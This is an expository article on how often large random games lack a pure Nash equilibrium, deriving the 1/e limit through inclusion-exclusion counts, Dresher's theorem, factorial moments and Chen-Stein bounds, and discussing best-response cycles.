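# Pure Nash equilibria in large random games and the role of long best-response cycles

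## Pure equilibria, best-response cycles and random games

A pure Nash equilibrium is a choice of one strategy for each player from which no player can gain by deviating alone. A game can have several pure equilibria or none. Since the 1950s, mathematicians and economists have studied how often games have none by drawing payoffs at random and calculating the probability that no pure equilibrium exists. If all the payoffs are independent draws from one continuous distribution, that probability tends to 1/e, about 37%, as the game gets larger. In a game without a pure equilibrium, players who take turns switching to their best available strategy never stop switching. Because there are finitely many combinations of strategies, the players eventually return to one they have already visited, which creates a best-response cycle. Many games with a pure equilibrium also have such cycles.

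### Games and equilibria

A finite game has n players, each with a finite set of strategies and a payoff function. A strategy profile is a choice of one strategy for every player, and each player's payoff function assigns a number to every profile. We assume for simplicity that every player has k strategies, so the game has kⁿ profiles. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against the other players' strategies. A pure equilibrium is a profile in which every player is playing a best response.

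*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) includes an example game in which two players only have to coordinate. Row chooses a or b, and Column chooses α or β. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **b** | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |

Switching alone from (a, α) lowers a player's payoff from 1 to −10, so (a, α) is a pure equilibrium, and so is (b, β). At the other two profiles, either player would gain 11 by switching alone.

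Matching pennies has no pure Nash equilibrium. Each player shows one side of a coin. Row wins a penny from Column if the sides match and loses a penny to Column if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The losing player can win by turning over their own coin. Start at (Heads, Heads), with Row's choice written first. Column is losing and switches to Tails, giving (Heads, Tails). Row is now losing and also switches to Tails, giving (Tails, Tails). Column then switches back to Heads, giving (Tails, Heads), and Row does the same, which returns the players to (Heads, Heads) after four moves.

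They can still reach an equilibrium by randomizing. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, and a mixed equilibrium is a combination of mixed strategies in which no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. In the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies, both players toss their coins. The coordination game has a mixed equilibrium in addition to its two pure ones. In it, each player picks each strategy with probability 1/2 and has an expected payoff of −4.5, far less than the 1 they would get in either pure equilibrium.

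Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. His proof defines a continuous map from the space of mixed profiles to itself, which shifts each player's probabilities towards the strategies that would do better than their present mix. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this map has a fixed point, and Nash showed that its fixed points are exactly the equilibria. The argument does not apply to pure profiles alone, because they are isolated points.

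Although mixed equilibria always exist, pure equilibria are worth studying, partly because they are easier to interpret. In a pure equilibrium, each player takes one definite action and has no reason to change it. Game theorists disagree about what a mixed equilibrium means. Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues (2019), in *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games*, recall that Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein could not agree on an interpretation when they wrote a textbook together, so they signed separate paragraphs.

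### Drawing the best responses as a graph

A game is generic if no player is ever indifferent between two of their own strategies, so that every best response is unique. Both examples above are generic. If all players but one keep their strategies fixed and the remaining player runs through all k options, the resulting k profiles form a line. In a two-player table, the lines are the rows and columns. With n players, every profile lies on n lines, one for each player, and the game has n·kⁿ⁻¹ lines in total. In a generic game, exactly one profile on each line is the best response of the player whose strategy varies along it. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) call this profile the winner of the line in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*.

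The vertices of the best-response graph are the strategy profiles, and each arrow represents one player switching to a best response that improves their payoff. In a generic game, a profile has one outgoing arrow for each player who is not already playing a best response. The pure equilibria are therefore exactly the sinks, the profiles with no outgoing arrows. In matching pennies, the graph is a cycle of four arrows. In the coordination game, each of the two equilibria is a sink with two incoming arrows.

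Two-player games can be drawn more simply as a strategy graph, which Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026) use throughout *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*. Its points are the 2k strategies instead of the k² profiles, and each strategy has a single arrow to the opponent's best response. In the coordination game, a and α point to each other, as do b and β. A pure equilibrium always forms a loop of two arrows because it consists of two strategies that are best responses to each other. In matching pennies, the arrows form a loop of four, from Row's Heads to Column's Tails, then to Row's Tails, Column's Heads and back to Row's Heads.

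Each arrow of the strategy graph corresponds to a profile in the best-response graph, made up of the two strategies it joins. A loop through l strategies of each player has 2l arrows, so it corresponds to a closed tour of 2l profiles. When l is at least 2, this tour is a best-response cycle of order l; matching pennies has a cycle of order 2. When l is 1, the two arrows stand for the same profile, which is an equilibrium. Karelas and colleagues observe that because each strategy has only one outgoing arrow, two different loops never share a strategy, and two paths that meet never separate.

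### No equilibrium forces a cycle

For any number of players, a best-response cycle is a closed loop of distinct profiles in the best-response graph. Every finite generic game without a pure Nash equilibrium has such a cycle. The graph of such a game has no sink, so every profile has at least one outgoing arrow, and the players can follow arrows indefinitely from any starting point. Since there are only kⁿ profiles, the path must revisit one after at most kⁿ moves. The part of the path between the two visits to the first repeated profile is a closed loop of distinct profiles.

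The loop has at least four profiles. A player who has just moved is at a best response and gains nothing by moving again, so at least two players must take part. Each must leave their original strategy and later return to it, which takes at least two moves.

The converse fails. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, give a two-player game with four strategies each, whose best responses are these:

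| Strategy number | Column's best response, if Row plays it | Row's best response, if Column plays it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |

The profile (3, 3) is a pure equilibrium. But if play starts at (1, 1) with Column to move, it goes through (1, 2), (2, 2) and (2, 1) and back to (1, 1), as in matching pennies. Where play ends up can depend on who moves first. From (3, 2), Row's best response leads to (2, 2) and into the cycle, while Column's leads directly to the equilibrium. According to Pangallo and colleagues, nearly half of all two-player games with 30 strategies per player have both a cycle and a pure equilibrium.

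### Cycles with and without a way out

The cycle in that four-by-four game is a trap, meaning a set of two or more profiles that can all reach one another by best responses and that no best response leaves. With two players, every cycle is a trap. At each profile on the cycle, the player who just moved is already playing a best response, so the only outgoing arrow is the opponent's move, which continues the cycle.

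Adding a third player can make it possible to escape a best-response cycle. Suppose players 1 and 2 have coins and player 3 has a light switch. With the light off, players 1 and 2 have the preferences of matching pennies, with player 1 wanting the sides to match. With the light on, both prefer Heads whatever the other does. Player 3 wants the light on when both coins show Heads and off otherwise. The only pure equilibrium is (Heads, Heads, On). With the light off, the four-step matching-pennies cycle remains, but (Heads, Heads, Off) now has two outgoing arrows, because player 2 wants to switch to Tails and player 3 wants to turn on the light. If the players move in the fixed order 1, 2, 3, player 2 always moves before player 3 at that profile, and the cycle never ends. If the next player to move is chosen at random, player 3 moves before player 2 there half the time, so play is certain to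 escape eventually. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021) give another three-player example in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, in which a cycle of four profiles traps play under a fixed order but not under a random one.

Some best-response cycles in three-player games have no exit. Johnston and colleagues reproduce a game studied by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell in which each profile of a cycle has exactly one outgoing arrow, leading to the next profile in the cycle, although the game has a pure equilibrium elsewhere. A game with a cycle therefore may or may not let best responses reach an equilibrium, and the literature has separate names for the properties that determine whether they can.

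A game is weakly acyclic if, from every profile, some best-response path leads to a pure equilibrium. The game with the light switch is weakly acyclic despite its cycle, but the four-by-four game is not. Whole families of familiar games are weakly acyclic and still have cycles. *Schedulers, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games* mentions games of perfect information, where players move in turn and see all earlier moves. In these games, best responses can reach an equilibrium from any profile, but a badly chosen sequence of them may cycle.

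A game is connected if it has a pure equilibrium and every profile that is not an equilibrium can reach every equilibrium by best responses. This condition is stronger than weak acyclicity. As Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) note in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, connectedness and the absence of cycles do not imply each other. The game with the light switch is connected but has a cycle. A coordination game with three strategies per player has no cycle but is not connected. If one player has chosen the first strategy and the other the second, best responses can bring them together on the first or the second, but never on the third.

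### Games that cannot cycle

Potential games, an important class that Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley analysed in 1996, have no cycles and always have a pure equilibrium. A game has a potential if each profile can be assigned a single number that goes up whenever any player gains by changing strategy alone, even though the players may care about quite different things.

Every finite potential game has a pure equilibrium. At a profile where the potential is highest, no player can gain by deviating, since the gain would raise the potential further. Improving moves cannot cycle, because the potential would have to rise at every step and yet return to its starting value. Any sequence of improving moves in such a game therefore visits each profile at most once and, if the players continue it as far as they can, ends at a pure equilibrium, as Yildiz (2024) explains in *Potential Games*.

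In Yildiz's example, each firm in a market chooses how much to produce and earns its output times the margin of price over cost, where the price depends on total output. The product of all the firms' outputs and that margin is a potential. It equals any one firm's profit times its rivals' outputs. Those outputs are positive and the firm does not control them, so when it changes its own output, the product rises exactly when its profit does. Matching pennies has no potential because its four improving moves form a cycle.

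### Drawing a game at random

Potential games have pure equilibria because of their special structure. To study games without such structure, most of the literature starts from a model in which each of the n·kⁿ payoffs, one for every player at every profile, is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. We call this the baseline model. Because the distribution is continuous, ties have probability zero, so the game is generic.

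Nothing discussed so far depends on the choice of payoff distribution. Whether a strategy is a best response depends only on how the player ranks the k payoffs along a line, and stretching or compressing the payoff scale doesn't change that ranking. Amiet and colleagues conclude that pure equilibria in random games behave the same way under very different payoff distributions, provided that ties are equally likely. In the baseline model, the k payoffs on a line are independent draws from the same distribution, so each is the largest with probability 1/k. Each player has only one line through a given profile, so each payoff is compared on only one line, and the best responses on different lines are therefore independent.

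One can therefore build the best-response graph without the payoffs, by picking a winner uniformly at random on each of the n·kⁿ⁻¹ lines. A given profile is a pure equilibrium if it is the winner on all n of its lines, which happens with probability k⁻ⁿ. There are kⁿ profiles, so the expected number of pure equilibria is exactly 1, whatever the size of the game, although many games can still have none.

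The random-winner form also gives meaning to statements about "a fraction of all games". Payoffs can take infinitely many values, but for given n and k there are only finitely many ways for the players to rank the profiles. Johnston and colleagues count each of these rankings without ties as one game, and they show that a game drawn uniformly from this finite set has the same distribution of best-response graphs as the random-winner procedure. Probabilities in the baseline model are thus shares of all generic games. For instance, a game with two players and two strategies each has four lines with two possible winners per line, which gives sixteen equally likely graphs. Two of these are the matching pennies cycle, one in each direction. A property holds "with high probability" when the share of games that have it tends to 1 as the game grows.

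Nobody draws real games at random. People design the rules of auctions and markets, so Pangallo and colleagues treat the random game as a null model, following Robert May's work in ecology. May found that large ecosystems with random interactions tend to be unstable. Many real ones have lasted a long time, so his finding raised the question of how they differ from random ones. Random games can serve the same purpose, but the share of all games with some property does not predict whether the next game someone plays will have it. For example, potential games are an appropriate model of congestion, where each person's payoff depends on how many others make the same choice. Yet Johnston and colleagues prove that, among generic games with a pure equilibrium, the share that are potential games shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows. They give every ranking equal weight because it is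 not obvious beforehand which structures deserve more.

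## Exact probabilities for games of a given size

Games in the baseline model have one pure equilibrium on average, but the probability that a game has none also depends on how often several equilibria occur in the same game. The average would be 1 if every game had exactly one equilibrium, and also if half the games had two and the rest had none.

### Which profiles can be equilibria together

Each line has only one winner. Two profiles on the same line cannot both be equilibria, so any two equilibria must differ in the strategies of at least two players. Dresher (1968), in *Probability of a Pure Equilibrium Point in n-Person Games*, proves this first and derives his other results from it.

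If no two profiles in a set share a line, whether each is an equilibrium is independent of the others. Take j such profiles. Each lies on n lines, so together they lie on nj different lines, and the winners on different lines are independent. All j profiles are equilibria when each wins on all n of its lines, which happens with probability 1/kⁿʲ.

Let Aⱼ be the number of ways to pick j profiles with no two on a common line. The expected number of sets of j equilibria is then Aⱼ/kⁿʲ, and the probability of no equilibrium is

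P(N = 0) = 1 − A₁/kⁿ + A₂/k²ⁿ − A₃/k³ⁿ + …

This is the method of inclusion and exclusion. A game with no equilibrium contributes only the leading 1 to the sum. A game with three equilibria contributes 1, minus 3 for the single equilibria, plus 3 for the pairs, minus 1 for the triple, which makes 0. In general, the contributions from a game with N equilibria are the terms in the expansion of (1 − 1)ᴺ, which is 0 for any positive N. Averaging over all games therefore gives the share that have no equilibrium.

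Any single profile can be an equilibrium, so A₁ = kⁿ and the first two terms cancel. Each player has kⁿ⁻¹ lines with at most one equilibrium on each, so no generic game has more than kⁿ⁻¹ equilibria, and the sum is therefore finite.

### Two players

In a two-player table, Aⱼ is the number of ways to choose j cells with no two in the same row or column, like rooks on a chessboard that cannot capture one another. There are C(k, j) ways to choose j of the k rows, the same number of ways to choose the columns, and j! ways to pair them up. The probability of no equilibrium is therefore

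P(N = 0) = Σ (−1)ʲ C(k, j)² j! / k²ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k.

When two players have two strategies each, there are four single cells and two diagonal pairs, so the probability of no pure Nash equilibrium is 1 − 4/4 + 2/16 = 1/8. This agrees with a direct count, since two of the sixteen possible best-response graphs are matching-pennies cycles.

The probability that a random two-by-two game has no pure equilibrium can also be checked against a catalogue. Each player can rank the four cells in 4! = 24 ways, so there are 24² = 576 games. *Classification of Two-Person Ordinal Bimatrix Games*, by Bárány, Lee and Shubik, sorts them into 78 classes, treating two games as the same if they differ only in the order of the rows or columns or in which player is which. Nine classes have no pure equilibrium, and each contains eight games, so 72 of the 576 games, or exactly 1/8, have none. The classes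 have to be weighted by size because a class of symmetric games has four members instead of eight. Without the weighting, the share would be 9/78, or about 11.5%.

With three strategies each, there are about 132 billion pairs of rankings but only 3⁶ = 729 best-response graphs. The formula gives the probability of no pure equilibrium as 1 − 9/9 + 18/81 − 6/729 = 156/729, or about 0.214. With ten strategies each, the first two terms again cancel. Pairs of strategy profiles then add 0.405, triples subtract 0.0864 and sets of four add 0.0106. Larger sets together change the total by less than 0.001, so the probability is about 0.328.

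| Strategies per player | Probability of no pure equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.214 |
| 4 | 0.258 |
| 5 | 0.283 |
| 10 | 0.328 |
| 20 | 0.349 |

Small games lack an equilibrium less often than large ones because they are less likely to have several. Two equilibria cannot share a row or column, so only two of the six pairs of cells in a two-by-two table can both be equilibria, compared with 4,050 of the 4,950 pairs in a ten-by-ten table. The average number of equilibria is 1 in both cases, so if fewer games have several, fewer must have none.

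The same counts give the probability of any other number of equilibria. Of the 729 three-by-three graphs, 156 have no equilibrium, 423 have one, 144 have two and 6 have three. Imelda Powers worked out the two-player distribution explicitly in a 1986 doctoral thesis. *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics* (Wiese and Heinrich, 2021) credits *A Note on the Probability of k Pure Nash Equilibria* (Stanford, 1995) with an exact formula for the distribution in random games.

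Karl Goldberg, Alan Goldman and Morris Newman were the first to derive the two-player formula, in a version that allows the players different numbers of strategies. They worked at the US National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, and derived the formula in a project on the mathematics of arms control for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In its progress report for the first half of 1967, the bureau called the limiting probability that an equilibrium exists, 1 − 1/e or about 63%, "surprisingly large". The corresponding limit for games of direct conflict is zero, as Goldman had shown in 1957. The three published their result in April 1968 in the bureau's *Journal of Research Volume 72B*.

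The limit follows from the formula. The term for sets of j equilibria equals

(1/j!) × [k(k − 1)…(k − j + 1)/kʲ]².

For any fixed j, the fraction in brackets tends to 1 as k grows, because each of its j factors does. The terms therefore approach 1/j! in size. No term is larger than 1/j! in size, so the terms for large j are negligible at every k, and taking the limit one term at a time is valid. The alternating sum therefore approaches 1 − 1 + 1/2 − 1/6 + 1/24 − …, which is 1/e.

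### When one player has many more strategies

If only one player's number of strategies grows, the probability tends to a different limit. Suppose Row has m strategies and Column has K. The formula becomes

P(N = 0) = Σ (−1)ʲ C(m, j) C(K, j) j! / (mK)ʲ, summed over j from 0 to the smaller of m and K.

For m = 2 this simplifies to (1/4)(1 − 1/K). It is 1/8 when Column has two strategies and 0.225 when Column has ten, but it never exceeds 1/4.

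The same result follows without the formula. Column has one best response to each of Row's two strategies, and only those two cells can be equilibria. With probability 1/K, both cells are in the same column. Row's best response in that column must then be one of the two, so the game has exactly one equilibrium. Otherwise the cells are in different columns, and each is an equilibrium with probability 1/2, independently of the other. In that case, the probability that neither is an equilibrium is 1/4.

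Powers (1990), in *Limiting Distributions of the Number of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria*, applies this argument to any number of players. Suppose one player's number of strategies grows while the other players' numbers stay fixed, and let M be the number of strategy combinations the others can play. The first player has one best response to each combination, and the probability that all M are different approaches 1 as that player's number of strategies grows. The M resulting profiles then share no lines, and each is an equilibrium with probability 1/M.

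The number of equilibria therefore approaches a binomial distribution, the distribution of the number of successes in M independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/M. The probability of no success is (1 − 1/M)ᴹ. With two players, M is just the number m of strategies that the other player keeps, so the limit is (1 − 1/m)ᵐ:

| Strategies kept by the other player | Limiting probability of no pure equilibrium |
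|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.296 |
| 10 | 0.349 |

In a three-player game where two players keep two strategies each, M is 4 and the limit is (3/4)⁴, about 0.316. These limits are all below 1/e, about 37%, so increasing only one player's number of strategies is not enough to bring the probability up to that level. As M grows, (1 − 1/M)ᴹ tends to 1/e, but Powers points out that taking the two limits one after the other does not prove what happens when several players' numbers of strategies grow at the same time.

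### Three players with two strategies each

The eight profiles of this game are the corners of a cube, and its twelve lines are the cube's edges. Each edge joins two profiles that differ in one player's strategy, so neighbouring corners cannot both be equilibria. The task is to count the sets of corners that contain no neighbours.

There are 28 pairs of corners, of which 12 are edges, leaving 16 pairs that are not neighbours. To count larger sets, we colour the corners alternately black and white, so that every edge joins a black corner to a white one. Each corner neighbours every corner of the other colour except the one diagonally opposite it through the centre of the cube. A set of three or more corners, no two of which are neighbours, must therefore be all one colour. Each colour has four corners, which give four sets of three and one set of four.

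| Corners in the set | Number of sets | Probability that all are equilibria | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | 8 | 1/8 | −1 |
| 2 | 16 | 1/64 | +1/4 |
| 3 | 8 | 1/512 | −1/64 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/4096 | +1/2048 |

The total is 481/2048, or about 0.235, nearly twice the probability for two players with two strategies each. Of the 4,096 possible best-response graphs, 962 have no equilibrium, 2,232 have one, 844 have two, 56 have three and 2 have four. Wiese and Heinrich count only the games in which best responses in a fixed order reach an equilibrium from every starting point. Their counts for three and four equilibria are also 56 and 2, so every game of this size with three or more equilibria has that property.

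### Why exact counts become unwieldy

The formula for P(N = 0) holds for any number of players, but the numbers Aⱼ are hard to obtain. With two players, each chosen cell removes one row and one column, so the number of cells still available depends only on how many have been chosen. With three or more players, it also depends on where the chosen cells are. On the cube, two black corners rule out all four white corners but leave the other two black ones available, whereas a black corner and the white corner opposite it rule out all the remaining corners.

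For four players with two strategies each, there are 743 sets of profiles in which no two share a line, compared with 35 for three players. Counting these sets by size gives a probability of about 0.296 that the game has no pure equilibrium. With five players there are 254,475 such sets, and with six there are nearly 20 billion.

Giving three players more strategies causes similar difficulties. If each player has k strategies, the largest possible set of equilibria has k² profiles, one for each combination of the first two players' strategies. These combinations form a k-by-k table, with player 3's strategy entered in each cell. Because no two of the profiles share a line, no strategy appears twice in any row or column, so the table is a Latin square. The last term of the formula therefore requires the number of Latin squares of order k, for which no simple formula is known. There are 2 of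 order two, 12 of order three, 576 of order four and 161,280 of order five.

Dresher tried to build up the three-player counts one profile at a time and made a mistake at the third step. He multiplied together the average numbers of places available for each new equilibrium, which is not valid when the choices at one step affect how many places remain at the next. For the cube, his expression gives 80/9 sets of three corners, but the correct count is 8. The error does not affect his main theorem, whose proof needs only upper and lower bounds on the counts.

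### Dresher's limit for any number of players

The National Bureau of Standards' *Projects and Publications of the Applied Mathematics Division* for the second half of 1967 lists Lambert Joel, Martin Pearl and R. D. Traub as working on games with more than two players. Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, proved the limit for such games in a memorandum of October 1968 and published a journal article on it in 1970. According to the memorandum, pure equilibria had been conjectured to be rare in these games, as they are in large games of direct conflict.

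The proof singles out one player, who has m strategies, and lets M be the number of strategy combinations available to the other players. Each combination defines a line of m profiles, at most one of which is an equilibrium. A set of j possible equilibria therefore consists of one profile from each of j different lines.

On each new line, there are at most m places to choose from. An equilibrium already placed on another line can rule out at most one of them, namely the profile where the chosen player uses the same strategy. When i equilibria are already in place, at least m − i places therefore remain. It follows that the jth term of the formula, ignoring its sign, is at most 1/j! and at least

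(1/j!) × (1 − 1/M)(1 − 2/M)…(1 − (j − 1)/M) × (1 − 1/m)(1 − 2/m)…(1 − (j − 1)/m).

If M and m both grow, every factor in parentheses other than 1/j! tends to 1, and the lower bound approaches the upper bound. The terms then approach 1/j!, as they do with two players, and the probability of no equilibrium approaches 1/e. This holds even if only two players' numbers of strategies grow and the others stay fixed.

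Dresher saw practical value in this result because decision-makers dislike leaving a choice to chance. The memorandum's preface overstates the result when it concludes that with many strategies "a mixed strategy is rarely an optimal one". More than a third of large random games have no pure equilibrium and so require at least one player to randomize.

Dresher's theorem also leaves out games that are large because they have many players. If everyone has two strategies, M doubles with each additional player but m remains 2. The factor 1 − 2/m is zero, so the lower bound gives no information from the third term on. The probability still tends to 1/e because, as *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game in expected polynomial time* (2025) notes, the number of equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1 in this case too. But proving this requires a method that does not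 depend on counting every possible set of equilibria.

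## Limit theorems and bounds on the chance of no equilibrium

Probabilists estimate P(N = 0) in games with many players using averages that each involve only a few profiles. In the baseline model, all these estimates depend on one number.

Call two profiles neighbours if they share a line. Each profile has n(k − 1) neighbours, because each of the n players can switch to k − 1 other strategies. Let

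δ = (1 + n(k − 1))/kⁿ.

The quantity δ is the share of all profiles taken up by one profile and its neighbours. It is also the probability that two profiles picked independently at random are identical or neighbours. With two players and ten strategies each, δ is 19/100. With ten players and two strategies each, it is 11/1024, or about 0.011. It tends to zero as the number of players grows, or as every player's number of strategies grows.

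### The mean and the second moment

The mean of 1 barely constrains P(N = 0). For example, a ten-by-ten game can have up to ten equilibria, so a mean of 1 is consistent with any P(N = 0) from 0 to 0.9.

Counting pairs of equilibria narrows the range. Let E[N(N − 1)] be the expected number of ordered pairs of different equilibria. There are kⁿ choices for the first profile, and the second can be any profile except the first and its neighbours. Both profiles in such a pair are equilibria with probability 1/k²ⁿ, so

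E[N(N − 1)] = kⁿ(kⁿ − 1 − n(k − 1))/k²ⁿ = 1 − δ.

Because the mean is 1, games with no equilibrium must be balanced by games with several. A game with two equilibria has one more than the average, a game with three has two more, and so on. Therefore

P(N = 0) = P(N = 2) + 2P(N = 3) + 3P(N = 4) + …

The expected number of ordered pairs is a similar sum with larger coefficients:

E[N(N − 1)] = 2P(N = 2) + 6P(N = 3) + 12P(N = 4) + …

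Every coefficient in the second sum is at least twice the corresponding one in the first, so P(N = 0) is at most (1 − δ)/2, which is below 1/2 for games of every size. For two players with two strategies each, the bound is 1/8. This is the exact probability, because no game of that size has more than two equilibria.

Chebyshev's inequality, the usual way of applying the second moment, gives a much weaker bound here. It bounds P(N = 0) by 1 − δ, the variance of N divided by the square of its mean. The inequality is more useful for counts whose mean grows. For example, Quattropani and Scarsini (2020), in *Efficiency of Equilibria in Games with Random Payoffs*, study games with many players and two strategies each, and count the profiles at which the players' average payoff exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is below a critical value, the expected count grows exponentially with the number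 of players and the typical fluctuations become small in comparison, so large games almost certainly have such a profile. The number of equilibria has mean 1 however large the game is, so its fluctuations never become small compared with its mean.

The second moment also gives only a weak lower bound on P(N = 0). In ten-by-ten games, E[N] is 1 and E[N(N − 1)] is 0.81. Both averages would be the same if 91% of games had one equilibrium, 0.9% had ten and the remaining 8.1% had none. These two averages allow P(N = 0) to be anywhere from 0.081 to 0.405, while the true value is 0.328.

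### Stopping the alternating sum early

The exact formula for P(N = 0) alternately adds and subtracts the expected number of sets of k equilibria, for k = 0, 1, 2, and so on. By the Bonferroni inequalities, stopping early gives an upper bound if the last term was added and a lower bound if it was subtracted.

These bounds follow from the contribution of a single game to the estimate. A game with no equilibrium contributes 1 wherever we stop. A game with three equilibria should contribute 0, but its running totals are 1, −2, 1 and 0. In general, if a game has N ≥ 1 equilibria and we stop after sets of size J, its running total is C(N − 1, J), with a plus sign if J is even and a minus sign if J is odd. Since this total should be 0, the estimate is never too low when the last term was added and never too high when it was subtracted.

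For ten-by-ten games, the terms calculated earlier give P(N = 0) < 0.405 when the sum stops at pairs, P(N = 0) > 0.319 when it stops at triples, and P(N = 0) < 0.3292 when it stops at sets of four. Including sets of five raises the lower bound to 0.3284.

The method also works for games with too many players for an exact count. Ten players with two strategies each have 1,024 profiles, which form 178,433,024 sets of three. We need the number of sets with no two neighbours:

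- There are 5,120 pairs of neighbours, and each can be combined with any of the 1,022 other profiles, so we subtract 5,232,640.
- This subtracts sets with two pairs of neighbours twice. There are 46,080 of these, so we add them back once.

No set of three profiles contains three pairs of neighbours, because two different profiles that each differ from a third in one player's choice differ from each other in two players' choices. This leaves 173,246,464 sets of three with no neighbours. Dividing by 1024³ gives 0.161 as the expected number of triples of equilibria. The expected number of pairs is (1 − δ)/2, or 0.495, so P(N = 0) is between 0.333 and 0.495. Including sets of four and five narrows the range to 0.365–0.372.

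As the game grows, the expected number of sets of j equilibria approaches 1/j!, as the next step of the argument shows. The successive bounds then approach these values:

| Largest sets included | Limit of the bound | Type of bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | lower |
| 2 | 1/2 | upper |
| 3 | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 | lower |
| 4 | 3/8 = 0.375 | upper |
| 5 | 11/30 ≈ 0.367 | lower |
| 6 | 53/144 ≈ 0.368 | upper |

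The bounds close in on 1/e, which is about 0.3679.

### Factorial moments and the Poisson limit

The jth factorial moment of N, E[N(N − 1)…(N − j + 1)], is the expected number of ordered lists of j different equilibria. It equals the number of ordered lists of j different profiles in which no two are neighbours, divided by kʲⁿ. Since there are kʲⁿ ordered lists of j profiles when repeats are allowed, the factorial moment is the probability that j profiles picked independently at random are all different and that no two are neighbours.

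This probability is easy to estimate. There are j(j − 1)/2 pairs among the j profiles, and each pair is the same profile or two neighbours with probability δ. The probability that this happens to at least one pair is at most the sum of these probabilities, so

1 − δ·j(j − 1)/2 ≤ E[N(N − 1)…(N − j + 1)] ≤ 1.

For any fixed j, the factorial moment therefore tends to 1 as δ tends to zero. Each set of j equilibria gives j! ordered lists, so the expected number of sets tends to 1/j!. No term in the alternating sum is larger than 1/j!, so we can again take the limit one term at a time, and P(N = 0) tends to 1/e. Unlike Dresher's, this argument covers games with many players and two strategies each, because it requires only that neighbours be a small share of all profiles.

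The factorial moments determine the rest of the distribution too. The probability of exactly r equilibria is another alternating sum of the expected numbers of sets, in which sets of size j have weight C(j, r). Taking the limit of each term gives

P(N = r) → 1/(e·r!).

This is the Poisson distribution with mean 1. Poisson distributions describe how many events occur when there are many independent opportunities, each with a small chance of success. In particular, P(N = 0) and P(N = 1) both tend to 1/e, about 0.368, and P(N = 2) tends to 1/(2e), about 0.184. Karelas and colleagues prove the limit for two players using factorial moments.

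| Number of pure equilibria | 2 players, 10 strategies each | 10 players, 2 strategies each | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.368 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.202 | 0.185 | 0.184 |
| 3 | 0.051 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| 4 or more | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.019 |

Among large random games with at least one pure equilibrium, about 58% have exactly one, and the average number is 1/(1 − 1/e), or about 1.58.

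### The Chen–Stein method

The Chen–Stein method gives an explicit bound on the error of the 1/e approximation for a game of a given size, which the limit alone does not provide. In 1972, Charles Stein published a way to measure how far the distribution of a sum of dependent random variables is from normal, and in 1975 Louis Chen adapted it to the Poisson distribution. *Two Moments Suffice for Poisson Approximations* (Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon, 1989) restated Chen's results in a form that is easier to apply.

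The method requires a dependency neighbourhood for each event being counted. This is a set of events, including the event itself, such that the event is independent, or nearly independent, of everything outside the set. In a random game, each event is that a given profile is an equilibrium, which depends only on the winners of the n lines through that profile. Profiles that are not its neighbours lie on other lines, whose winners are independent of these. A profile and its neighbours therefore form a suitable neighbourhood, which contains 1 + n(k − 1) profiles.

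The error bound is built from three terms:

- **b₁** is the sum, over every profile s and every profile t in its neighbourhood, of P(s is an equilibrium) × P(t is an equilibrium). Here it is kⁿ × (1 + n(k − 1)) × 1/k²ⁿ, which is δ.
- **b₂** is the same kind of sum for the probability that s and t are both equilibria, leaving out the case where t is s. Here it is zero, because neighbours cannot both be equilibria.
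- **b₃** measures how much an event depends on events outside its neighbourhood. Here it is also zero.

Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon (1990), in *Poisson Approximation and the Chen-Stein Method*, describe b₁ as a measure of neighbourhood size and b₂ as the expected number of neighbours of an event that has occurred. Their theorem for a count with mean λ is

|P(N = 0) − e^(−λ)| ≤ (b₁ + b₂ + b₃)(1 − e^(−λ))/λ.

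With λ = 1, this becomes

|P(N = 0) − 1/e| ≤ (1 − 1/e)δ ≈ 0.63(1 + n(k − 1))/kⁿ.

| Game | δ | Error bound | P(N = 0) | Actual gap to 1/e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 players, 2 strategies each | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.125 | 0.243 |
| 2 players, 10 strategies each | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.328 | 0.039 |
| 2 players, 20 strategies each | 0.098 | 0.062 | 0.349 | 0.019 |
| 4 players, 2 strategies each | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.296 | 0.072 |
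| 10 players, 2 strategies each | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.366 | 0.002 |

The bound is of little use for the smallest games, and for the larger ones it is roughly three times the actual gap. The same bound applies to the error in the probability that N falls in any given set of values, such as the odd numbers.

When b₃ is zero, b₂ − b₁ is the difference between the second moment of the count and that of a Poisson variable with the same mean. Calculating b₁ and b₂ takes about as much work as calculating the first two moments, which explains the title of the 1989 paper. But Arratia and colleagues point out that two moments alone cannot determine a distribution. The imaginary ten-by-ten distribution, with 91% of games having exactly one equilibrium, has the right mean and second moment but is far from Poisson. The method also uses the fact that each profile is independent of all but its neighbours,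 which rules this distribution out.

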